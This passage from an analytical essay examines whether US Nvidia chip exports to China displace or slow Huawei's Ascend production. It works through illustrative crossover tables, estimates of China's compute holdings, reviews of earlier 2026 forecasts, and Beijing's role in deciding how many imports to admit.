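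Better software can increase performance as much as a new generation of chips. Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis test in which the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 tokens (pieces of text) a second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. If Chinese companies use 30% of an Ascend's theoretical computing power today, raising that to 45% would have the same effect as 50% more chips, without more memory or wafers.

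DeepSeek's attempt to train its R2 model on Ascend chips showed how much CANN still needed to improve. Even with help from Huawei's engineers, DeepSeek couldn't complete a training run and went back to Nvidia chips. It later optimised its V4 model for Ascend. This is progress, but running a finished model is easier than training one, which requires thousands of chips to exchange data constantly for weeks.

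Frontier training in China still runs mainly on Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues said this about DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot in 2025 and didn't expect it to change soon. *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026) reached the same conclusion in July 2026, even though domestic chips had passed half of the Chinese market. ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American data centre, so that work also gave Huawei's engineers nothing to learn from.

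Guaranteed state purchases can't easily replace such customers. Miller cites press reports that up to 80% of China's AI chips may have been idle in 2025, partly because state-owned companies ran their data centres badly. Huawei earns revenue from Ascend chips that sit idle but learns very little from them. Under Beijing's H200 quota, Huawei will gain experience mostly in inference.

The effect may be smaller than this suggests because large AI companies can support several kinds of chip at once, as Anthropic does. Huawei has also made switching easier by releasing much of CANN's code and designing the 950 to support CUDA's style of programming.

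Epoch AI expects Chinese labs to help improve CANN because compute is scarce and export controls push their work onto Ascend. This is close to Huang's argument, which is strongest for software. But nobody has measured how much faster CANN improves when Nvidia's chips are scarce, and the labs still choose those chips when they can get them.

### Who pays for the next factory

Imports that don't reduce Huawei's sales today could still matter if they reduce profit that would have paid for new factories. The timing of Chinese investment doesn't support a strong link. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei's spending on chipmaking equipment went from almost nothing in 2022 to $7.3 billion in 2024, when it was the fourth-largest buyer in the world. Nvidia's Chinese sales also grew quickly in those years. The state's main chip fund, which has put $2 billion into CXMT, started its third phase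 in May 2024, seven months before Washington restricted HBM and almost a year before it stopped sales of the H20.

Huawei didn't need accelerator profits to build factories. Its equipment spending in 2024 was nearly as large as its reported accelerator revenue for all of 2025, so much of the money must have come from elsewhere, such as its phone and telecommunications businesses. Losing TSMC as a supplier in 2020 gave it a reason to build factories regardless of how many chips Nvidia sold.

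CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reports that in February 2025 Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping about a network of more than 2,000 companies working towards over 70% self-sufficiency in chips by 2028. The H20 was still on sale in China at the time. Patel and colleagues conclude that selling American chips wouldn't slow this effort, because China's drive for self-sufficiency began before the controls. These examples show that investment can grow quickly alongside imports, but not whether it would have grown faster without them.

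CXMT's memory is the best example of scarcity leading directly to new production. A Shenzhen broker said that a unit of HBM3E in China had risen in price from several hundred dollars to about $4,000 in a year. At a yield of 25%, each working chip costs CXMT about 2.8 times what it would at SK Hynix's 70%, if other costs are the same. Few Chinese buyers would want CXMT's memory if they could get SK Hynix's at the normal price. Because they can't, CXMT can start selling early and learn by producing. But CXMT has this opportunity because of controls on memory. Accelerator imports would reduce it only if they cut orders for Ascends so much that Huawei needed less memory.

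Because of the same shortage, high Ascend prices may be enriching memory dealers more than Huawei or SMIC. Huawei's 950DT accelerator has four stacks of memory. At the broker's price, they would cost about $14,000 more in total than a year earlier, assuming the old price was $500 a stack. Huawei recently raised the price of the 950DT by at most about $12,000. The comparison is rough, because Huawei's increase came over two months instead of a year and Huawei may pay less than the broker's price for memory.

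Expected sales matter more for factories that have not been built yet. The TMTPost column says a new line of SMIC's most advanced kind takes three to five years to build and bring up to good yields, so a line ordered now would open between 2029 and 2031. By then memory may be much less scarce, and domestic makers could have to compete with Nvidia for buyers. Kunlunxin, Baidu's chip company, already seems worried about this. According to the column, it has asked investors in its planned share sale to promise to buy chips worth three to seven times what they invest, which it would have little reason to do if it expected the shortage to last.

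## Forecasting who will hold compute

A forecast of a country's compute has to cover the chips its companies can get this year and the factories it will have around 2030, and imports may push the two in opposite directions. In any one year,

new compute = imports × (1 − displacement) + domestic output + rented capacity

Domestic output here means what local makers would have sold in a given year without the imports. The dispute over Nvidia's sales to China is partly about imports displacing domestic output that year and partly about how they change its growth in later years.

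Forecasters also have to decide whether "holding" compute means hosting, owning or using it. ByteDance rents a large cluster in Johor, Malaysia, from Oracle, so that compute is located in Malaysia, owned by an American company and used by a Chinese one. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts by location and finds that 72% of the AI compute sold since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself.

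### When importing stops paying

Suppose a country's chip makers produce 100 units of compute in the first year. Without imports, their output grows 60% a year. With imports of 200 units a year, it grows 45%, because the makers earn less and their customers write less software for their chips. Also suppose that imports don't displace any domestic sales in the year they arrive.

| Year | Compute that year, no imports | Compute that year, with imports | Total so far, no imports | Total so far, with imports |
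|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 300 | 100 | 300 |
| 2 | 160 | 345 | 260 | 645 |
| 3 | 256 | 410 | 516 | 1,055 |
| 4 | 410 | 505 | 926 | 1,560 |
| 5 | 655 | 642 | 1,581 | 2,202 |
| 6 | 1,049 | 841 | 2,630 | 3,043 |
| 7 | 1,678 | 1,129 | 4,307 | 4,173 |

Importing gives the country more new compute in each of the first four years, and refusing imports gives it more from the fifth. The cumulative totals cross in the seventh. If the first year is 2026, the crossovers come in 2030 and 2032. Old chips also drop out of use, and IFP's *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) finds that recent generations were used to train leading models for about four years. If only chips from the last four years are counted, the two policies are almost level in the sixth year, and refusing imports is ahead in the seventh.

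These dates depend on made-up growth rates, so it's worth seeing how far they move.

| Change to the example | Yearly compute crosses in year | Total compute crosses in year |
|---|---|---|
| Growth with imports is 30% | 5 | 6 |
| Growth with imports is 45% (the original) | 5 | 7 |
| Growth with imports is 50% | 6 | 8 |
| Growth with imports is 55% | 7 | 9 |
| Growth with imports is 59% | 9 | 12 |
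| Growth with imports is 60% | Never | Never |
| Each import displaces a quarter of a domestic unit | 5 | 7 |
| Imports slow growth only after year 4 | 7 | 9 |
| Imports also grow 60% a year | Never | Never |
| Domestic output can't exceed 500 | Never | Never |

Any constant gap in growth eventually produces a crossover, because a fixed 200 units becomes smaller relative to domestic output as that output compounds. The existence of a crossover therefore follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence about the chip industry. With a gap of one percentage point, the crossovers come in 2034 and 2037, and nobody can forecast chip output that far ahead.

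The crossover doesn't happen if imports don't slow domestic growth, if imports grow as fast as domestic output would have, or if domestic output hits a low enough ceiling, which in the example is anything below about 640 units. Equipment controls could impose such a ceiling on China, in which case protection would not produce the expected growth.

The timing of the slowdown matters more than same-year displacement. If each imported unit displaces a quarter of a domestic one, neither crossover changes year. But growth may slow only once Chinese factories have spare capacity, and if the slowdown starts after the fourth year, both crossovers come two years later.

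A large part of the disagreement is therefore about how long a compute advantage matters, though people rarely state their view on this. A forecaster who thinks AI competition will be mostly settled by 2030 should count imports as a gain for China, even if they accept everything Huang says about Huawei. A forecaster who cares about 2035 should focus mainly on the growth gap and can almost ignore this year's shipments.

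A forecaster can also weight the years instead of picking a cutoff. In the original example, refusing imports yields more overall only if a unit of compute is worth more than about 56% of a unit acquired the year before. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. At that pace, a unit is only 40% as large a share of the world's new compute as it was a year earlier. Measured by share, importing yields about twice as much over all years combined, because a domestic industry growing 60% a year has a shrinking share under either policy. World sales won't keep growing that fast for a decade, so this overstates the case for importing, but the result depends heavily on whether the forecaster measures chips or shares.

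### How much compute China has now

Analysts usually count compute in H100-equivalents. They divide a chip's peak calculating speed by that of Nvidia's H100 and multiply by the number of chips. The unit doesn't account for memory, so it understates the usefulness of chips such as the H20.

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up every source it identifies. None of these figures includes H200s sold under the new licences.

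| Source | Median estimate, million H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 0.46 | 0.40–0.57 |
| Smuggled chips | 0.45 | 0.19–1.35 |
| Chinese-made chips | 0.90 | 0.56–1.10 |
| Rented abroad | 1.03 | 0.60–1.80 |
| Total | 2.8 | 1.8–4.8 |

ChinaTalk then estimated the total from how much compute Chinese AI services and training runs need, and also got 2.8 million. The match gives only limited support to that figure, because the demand estimate depends on the assumption that 20% of China's chips are in use at any moment. At 30% the estimate would be 1.9 million, and at 10% it would be 5.6 million.

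The figure for compute inside China is better supported. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smuggled compute through 2025 came to 660,000 H100-equivalents (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), about a third of China's total. That implies a total of roughly 2 million, close to ChinaTalk's figure of 1.8 million excluding rentals.

The estimate of rented compute is the least reliable. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. Even the lower bound is more than the 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. The US Commerce Department gave no figure when it restricted rentals in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026).

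Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that the investment bank Jefferies expects the rule to cost Nvidia $44–62 billion of data-centre revenue next year. At about $40,000 for a B300, that is 1.1 to 1.6 million chips, or 2.5 to 3.5 million H100-equivalents, which gives a rough guess at the size of the rental market. The true number is probably lower, because the revenue includes networking equipment and some of the affected data centres also serve other customers. Even half that many would exceed ChinaTalk's median estimate of all the compute China had rented.

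Any forecast of what Chinese labs can do should include the chips they rent. ByteDance trained its Seed models in an American data centre, which casts doubt on ChinaTalk's suspicion that distance keeps Chinese companies from using foreign data centres for large training runs.

### Forecasts for 2026

Most published forecasts for 2026 assumed that American chips would add to China's supply without changing its domestic output. IFP wrote in December 2025 that sales "would likely do little to slow China's indigenization efforts", and built its scenarios on that basis. Without exports or smuggling, it expected the United States to get 21 to 49 times as much of the compute made in 2026 as China. With unrestricted H200 sales, it expected that ratio to fall to between 1.2 and 6.7, though the body of the analysis gives 1.3 as the lowest figure.

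Much of that spread comes from the number format chips use in calculations. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips can calculate with four-bit numbers, which triples their speed, while the H200 needs at least eight bits. If American companies learn to use four-bit numbers widely, the H200 is much weaker by comparison and the American lead is larger. The rest of the spread depends mainly on how many chips China wants and whether making them reduces American supply.

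IFP later argued that H200s compete with newer chips for the same memory and packaging, so the roughly 250,000 that Nvidia had made for China by then had taken capacity from American customers. Whether exports come out of American supply makes little difference to the ratio of American to Chinese compute when exports are small. If the United States has 30 units and China has 1, sending China 2 cuts the American lead to 10-fold if the chips are additional and 9.3-fold if they come out of American supply. Sending 10 cuts it to 2.7-fold or 1.8-fold.

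McGuire's median forecast of Huawei's output was 400,000 accelerators in 2025, 1 million in 2026 and 2 million in 2027, and the high forecast doubled each number. To estimate the effect of exports, McGuire then added 3 million H200s in 2026 and 4.5 million in 2027, leaving Huawei's output unchanged.

Early in 2026, the AI policy researcher Erich Grunewald forecast that China would acquire compute equal to about 320,000 B300s that year, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. About 60% would be legally imported H200s and about 25% Huawei Ascends. A B300 is equivalent to about 2.3 H200s at eight-bit precision, so the forecast implied at least 440,000 H200s. Grunewald saw only a remote chance that Beijing would block them.

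*Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China*, a brief from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, calculated that the January rule would allow China to buy about 890,000 H200s. It concluded that buying all of them would raise China's processing power by more than 250% over its projected 2026 baseline.

| Forecast | Expected for 2026 | Estimates from late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| McGuire, Huawei output | 1 million, or 2 million in the high case | 1.5 million |
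| McGuire, H200 scenario | 3 million | Fewer than 140,000 sold |
| Grunewald, H200s | At least 440,000 | Fewer than 140,000 sold |
| Grunewald, Huawei Ascends | About 180,000 H100-equivalents | 880,000 H100-equivalents |
| IAPS, H200s at the cap | 890,000 | Fewer than 140,000 sold |

The estimates of Huawei's output in the last column come from Epoch AI. They are uncertain, but the forecast errors are large enough to be clear anyway.

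The forecasts overstated imports and understated Chinese output. McGuire's high case for 2025, which was double the highest public estimates, almost exactly matched Epoch AI's estimate of 800,000. Output was higher than forecast partly because Huawei was still using stockpiled dies and memory, and partly because it shipped half of its 2026 chips with ordinary memory. Patel and colleagues also missed the ordinary-memory workaround in their 2025 forecast.

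Grunewald's total may have been about right despite both mistakes. His 320,000 B300s come to about 730,000 H100-equivalents, and the top of his range is about 1.4 million. Huawei's 880,000 and at most 140,000 H200s add up to about 1 million before counting smuggled chips and other Chinese makers. But legal H200s were at most 14% of that total, instead of 60%.

A low estimate of domestic output also makes the effect of imports look larger. IAPS's figure of 250% implies domestic output equivalent to no more than about 360,000 H200s. The same 890,000 chips would roughly double China's new compute if the baseline were Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei alone. That is still a very large effect, but a forecaster who used IAPS's figure in January 2026 would have overestimated how much China needed American chips, and therefore how likely Beijing was to accept them.

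McGuire's main conclusion has held up better than the chip counts. The median case put Huawei at under 3% of Nvidia's compute in 2026 and the high case at 4%, while Epoch AI estimates just under 4%. IFP's range of 21 to 49 times is also consistent with Epoch AI's figures, which imply a 26-fold gap between the two companies, though IFP compares countries. These comparisons do not test the assumption that imports leave Chinese output unchanged, because too few H200s arrived to displace domestic chips.

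### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI's September 2026 forecast bases Huawei's output on memory supply. It doesn't include Nvidia's sales in China as a factor, which amounts to assuming that they displace none of that output. Its 2026 figures are 880,000 H100-equivalents for Huawei and 23 million for Nvidia. For 2028, it projects about 1 million for Huawei if it uses only Chinese HBM and nearly 100 million for Nvidia, which would reduce Huawei's output to about 1% of Nvidia's.

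Huawei does better on memory bandwidth, which matters more for running models. On that measure, output with Chinese HBM rises from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028. The forecast is too recent to score properly, but its 2026 figure counts 240,000 accelerators with Chinese HBM that Huawei probably won't get this year. Excluding them all would lower Huawei's share from 3.8% to 3.3%.

The range of forecasts widens after 2028. In a scenario that is optimistic about Chinese memory makers, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could produce 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, or 12% to 18% of what it expects Nvidia to produce in 2028. Huawei also plans to stack its processor dies vertically to make up for SMIC's older machines, but the first Ascend designed that way is due in 2030, and Huawei aims to match the density of the most advanced processes in 2031.

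Importing 890,000 H200s a year from 2026 to 2030 would bring China about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in total. If Huawei's output rose from 1 million H100-equivalents in 2028 to 12 million in 2030, it would be growing about 3.5-fold a year. If imports delayed that growth by a year, Huawei would make about 3.5 million in 2030 instead of 12 million, a loss nearly twice the total gain from imports. A delay of about five months would cancel the gain.

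H200s seem unlikely to cause such a delay, though. CXMT's expansion depends on equipment and memory orders, and those orders would fall only if Huawei had trouble selling its chips. There is also much less growth to lose if Chinese memory makers miss the optimistic scenario.

Bernstein's *中国AI芯片大报告* ("Big report on Chinese AI chips") forecast that domestic makers' share of the Chinese market would rise from 17% in 2023 to 55% by 2027. Bernstein attributed the rise to American export controls, which mean that Chinese makers no longer have to compete with the best foreign chips. It also thought the industry might be short of customers instead of capacity by 2027, which would push prices down. Aigazine, a technology news site, gives the figures for 2028 as $91 billion of Chinese output and $88 billion of demand.

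Bernstein's forecast for the early years looks good so far. It expected Chinese makers to supply $19 billion of accelerators in 2026, according to a summary by gotodistance in the forum post *Chinese semiconductor thread II*. They will probably sell about $24 billion, if Huawei again makes half. Higher prices explain some of the difference, and the sharp price rises of 2026 also make a surplus in 2027 look unlikely.

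The 2028 forecast depends heavily on demand growing about 33% a year, from $37 billion in 2025 to $88 billion in 2028. At 60% a year, demand would reach about $150 billion, and the same Chinese output would cover only 60% of it. ChinaTalk notes that the world's use of AI models has grown about fivefold a year. Spending won't grow nearly that fast because prices per unit of compute fall, but 33% seems low. In its *2026 China AI Chip Industry*, the Taiwanese market research firm TrendForce disagrees with Bernstein and sees the gap between Chinese demand and supply still widening.

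Supply is also doubtful. Bernstein's $91 billion forecast would require more than 4.5 million accelerators at $20,000 each, roughly the price Epoch AI assumes for the Ascend 950DT. Epoch AI's estimate for 2028 works out to about 1 million of Huawei's next model, the 960. Even if other Chinese makers together matched that, the industry would have fewer than half the chips Bernstein's forecast requires. But better chips will sell for more and Huawei may keep using ordinary memory, so both forecasts could be partly right.

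If Bernstein is right, displacement will rise from almost zero to nearly one within about two years. A forecaster who assumes zero displacement because factories are full today should extend that assumption to 2028 only if they also forecast that the factories will still be full then.

### Beijing's decision as a separate variable

The largest error in the 2026 forecasts had little to do with displacement. McGuire, IFP and Grunewald modelled what Washington would allow and what Chinese companies would buy, and gave too little weight to Beijing. Legal imports are really the smallest of four numbers:

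imports = the least of (what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits, what Nvidia supplies, what buyers want)

Each of these limits has been the smallest at some point, except perhaps the last. The smallest was Washington's ban for the H20 in April 2025, Beijing's quota for the H200 in 2026, and Nvidia's own supply for the RTX Pro 5500. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China's massive $70 billion GPU order* reports that Chinese orders had reached $70 billion. The 1% that Nvidia could fill is about 60,000 cards.

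Nvidia was no better than outsiders at predicting which constraint would bind. In May 2026, according to the news site Forkast, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "largely conceded" the Chinese market to Huawei and told investors to expect nothing from future approvals. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips in China in the quarter to October.

Beijing's choice needs its own probability because the possible outcomes are so far apart. Suppose a forecaster in January 2026 had given a 50% chance that Beijing would admit all 890,000 chips under IAPS's reading of the cap, a 35% chance of a quota of 200,000 and a 15% chance of a complete block. The average is 515,000 chips, which is more than 300,000 chips from any of the three outcomes. It is better to publish a forecast for each outcome, with its probability, because an average with error bars would hide the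 three separate possibilities.

A small chance of refusal was already hard to justify by January 2026, because Beijing had turned companies away from two weaker Nvidia chips. IFP knew about both cases but reasoned that the H200 was different because no Chinese chip could compete with it. Chinese companies did want the H200, and sensibly so, but its lead was a poor guide to the decisions of a government that was thinking about the country's chip factories in 2030.

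Beijing's decision also depends on other parts of the forecast, so drawing it independently of them would be a mistake. Beijing has more reason to let H200s in if Chinese memory makers fall behind schedule than if they do well. If it admitted exactly enough chips to cover what Chinese factories couldn't supply, China's compute would equal its demand however many chips the factories made. A forecaster who varied imports and domestic output independently would then give too wide a range for the total.

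Beijing has been much stricter than that so far. By TMTPost's figures, Chinese supply fell about 1.6 million chips short of demand in 2026, while approvals may not reach 200,000. A forecast for 2027 therefore depends on whether Beijing will allow more imports to fill the shortfall. It should also assign a low probability to large imports that displace many domestic chips, because Beijing would probably restrict imports in that case.

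The new American limit on renting chips could change Beijing's stance on H200s. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026) reports that the rule takes effect after 90 days, while Morrison Foerster gives the date as 19 November. Either way, most of its effect will come in 2027. Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026) reports that the rule also requires licences for five more countries. Renting let Beijing protect Huawei at home while ByteDance and others trained their models on Nvidia chips abroad. Without rented chips, refusing H200s hurts Chinese AI companies much more.

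The 600,000 chips in Hong Kong are the obvious replacement for the compute China rents. If Beijing released them all, they would make up for more than half of the rented compute ChinaTalk estimates. They add to no one's compute while they sit unused, and according to IFP, their memory and packaging could have gone into newer chips for American data centres.
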